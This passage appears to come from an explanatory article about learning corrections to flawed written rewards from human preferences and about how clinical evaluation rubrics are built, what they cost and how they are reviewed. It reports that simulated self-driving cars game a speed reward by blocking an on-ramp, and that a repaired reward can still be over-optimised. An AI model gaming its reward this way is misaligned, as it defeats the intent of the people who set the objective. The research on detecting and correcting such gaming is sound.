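They tested the method on simulated control tasks, not language models. In one task, the written reward for a fleet of self-driving cars is the average speed of traffic. The cars learn to block a highway's on-ramp, which keeps slower vehicles from merging. People would compare this behaviour with a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A neural network learns g from their choices, the fleet trains again on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

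Many corrections could explain the same choice. Suppose the written reward gives the blocking behaviour 10 points and ordinary driving 7, but people prefer ordinary driving. Adding 5 points to ordinary driving would fix the order, but it would also reward any mistakes the reference drivers made. Subtracting 5 from blocking fixes the order without this side effect. The training loss therefore has three parts:

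L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on people's choices. L⁺ penalises corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. For pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, L⁻ penalises changes to the preferred behaviour's score, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected behaviour. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so the method can still raise scores that the written reward set too low.

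After two rounds of correction, the method outperformed every other method in three of the four tasks, and in the traffic task it matched learning a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or outperformed them all in every task. Replacing the three-part loss with the usual one made the results worse and less stable. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered performance, so it could still be over-optimised.

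The design reverses that of OpenAI's safety reward, in which written rules correct a learned score. A developer could try this with a rubric by having physicians compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's and fitting a correction to their choices. But the simulated preferences came from the true reward function, which accounts for every fault. If a physician overlooks a fault in both answers, their choice can't help correct the reward for that fault.

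### Where experts are still needed

Experts matter most where a model lacks knowledge, and their time is the main cost. Clinicians who wrote rubrics for *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reported a median of 18 minutes per case, or about $29.50 per rubric, while a model-written rubric cost about $0.02. For all 823 cases, the totals are roughly $24,000 for clinicians and $14 for the model.

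Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. At $29.50 each, 5,000 rubrics would cost about $150,000, which is a lot for a university group but little for a company training a leading model. The full cost would be higher because this rate doesn't include review by a second expert.

Reviewing a model's draft should be quicker than writing from scratch, but common review procedures are better at removing bad criteria than at finding missing ones. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts voted on each proposed criterion and suggested changes, and a criterion needed two votes to be kept. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model flagged possible faults in experts' criteria, and an expert decided whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds of this review. Neither procedure has a step for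 checking what the list as a whole leaves out.

In APTER, Wang and colleagues let experts propose adding, removing or rewriting an entry in the general list of criteria when they trace a disagreement with the judge model to that list. The list stays fixed during each training run, and the method never changes it automatically. Experts therefore spend their time on responses that have already exposed a problem, but they can miss an omission that never causes a disagreement in the samples they inspect.
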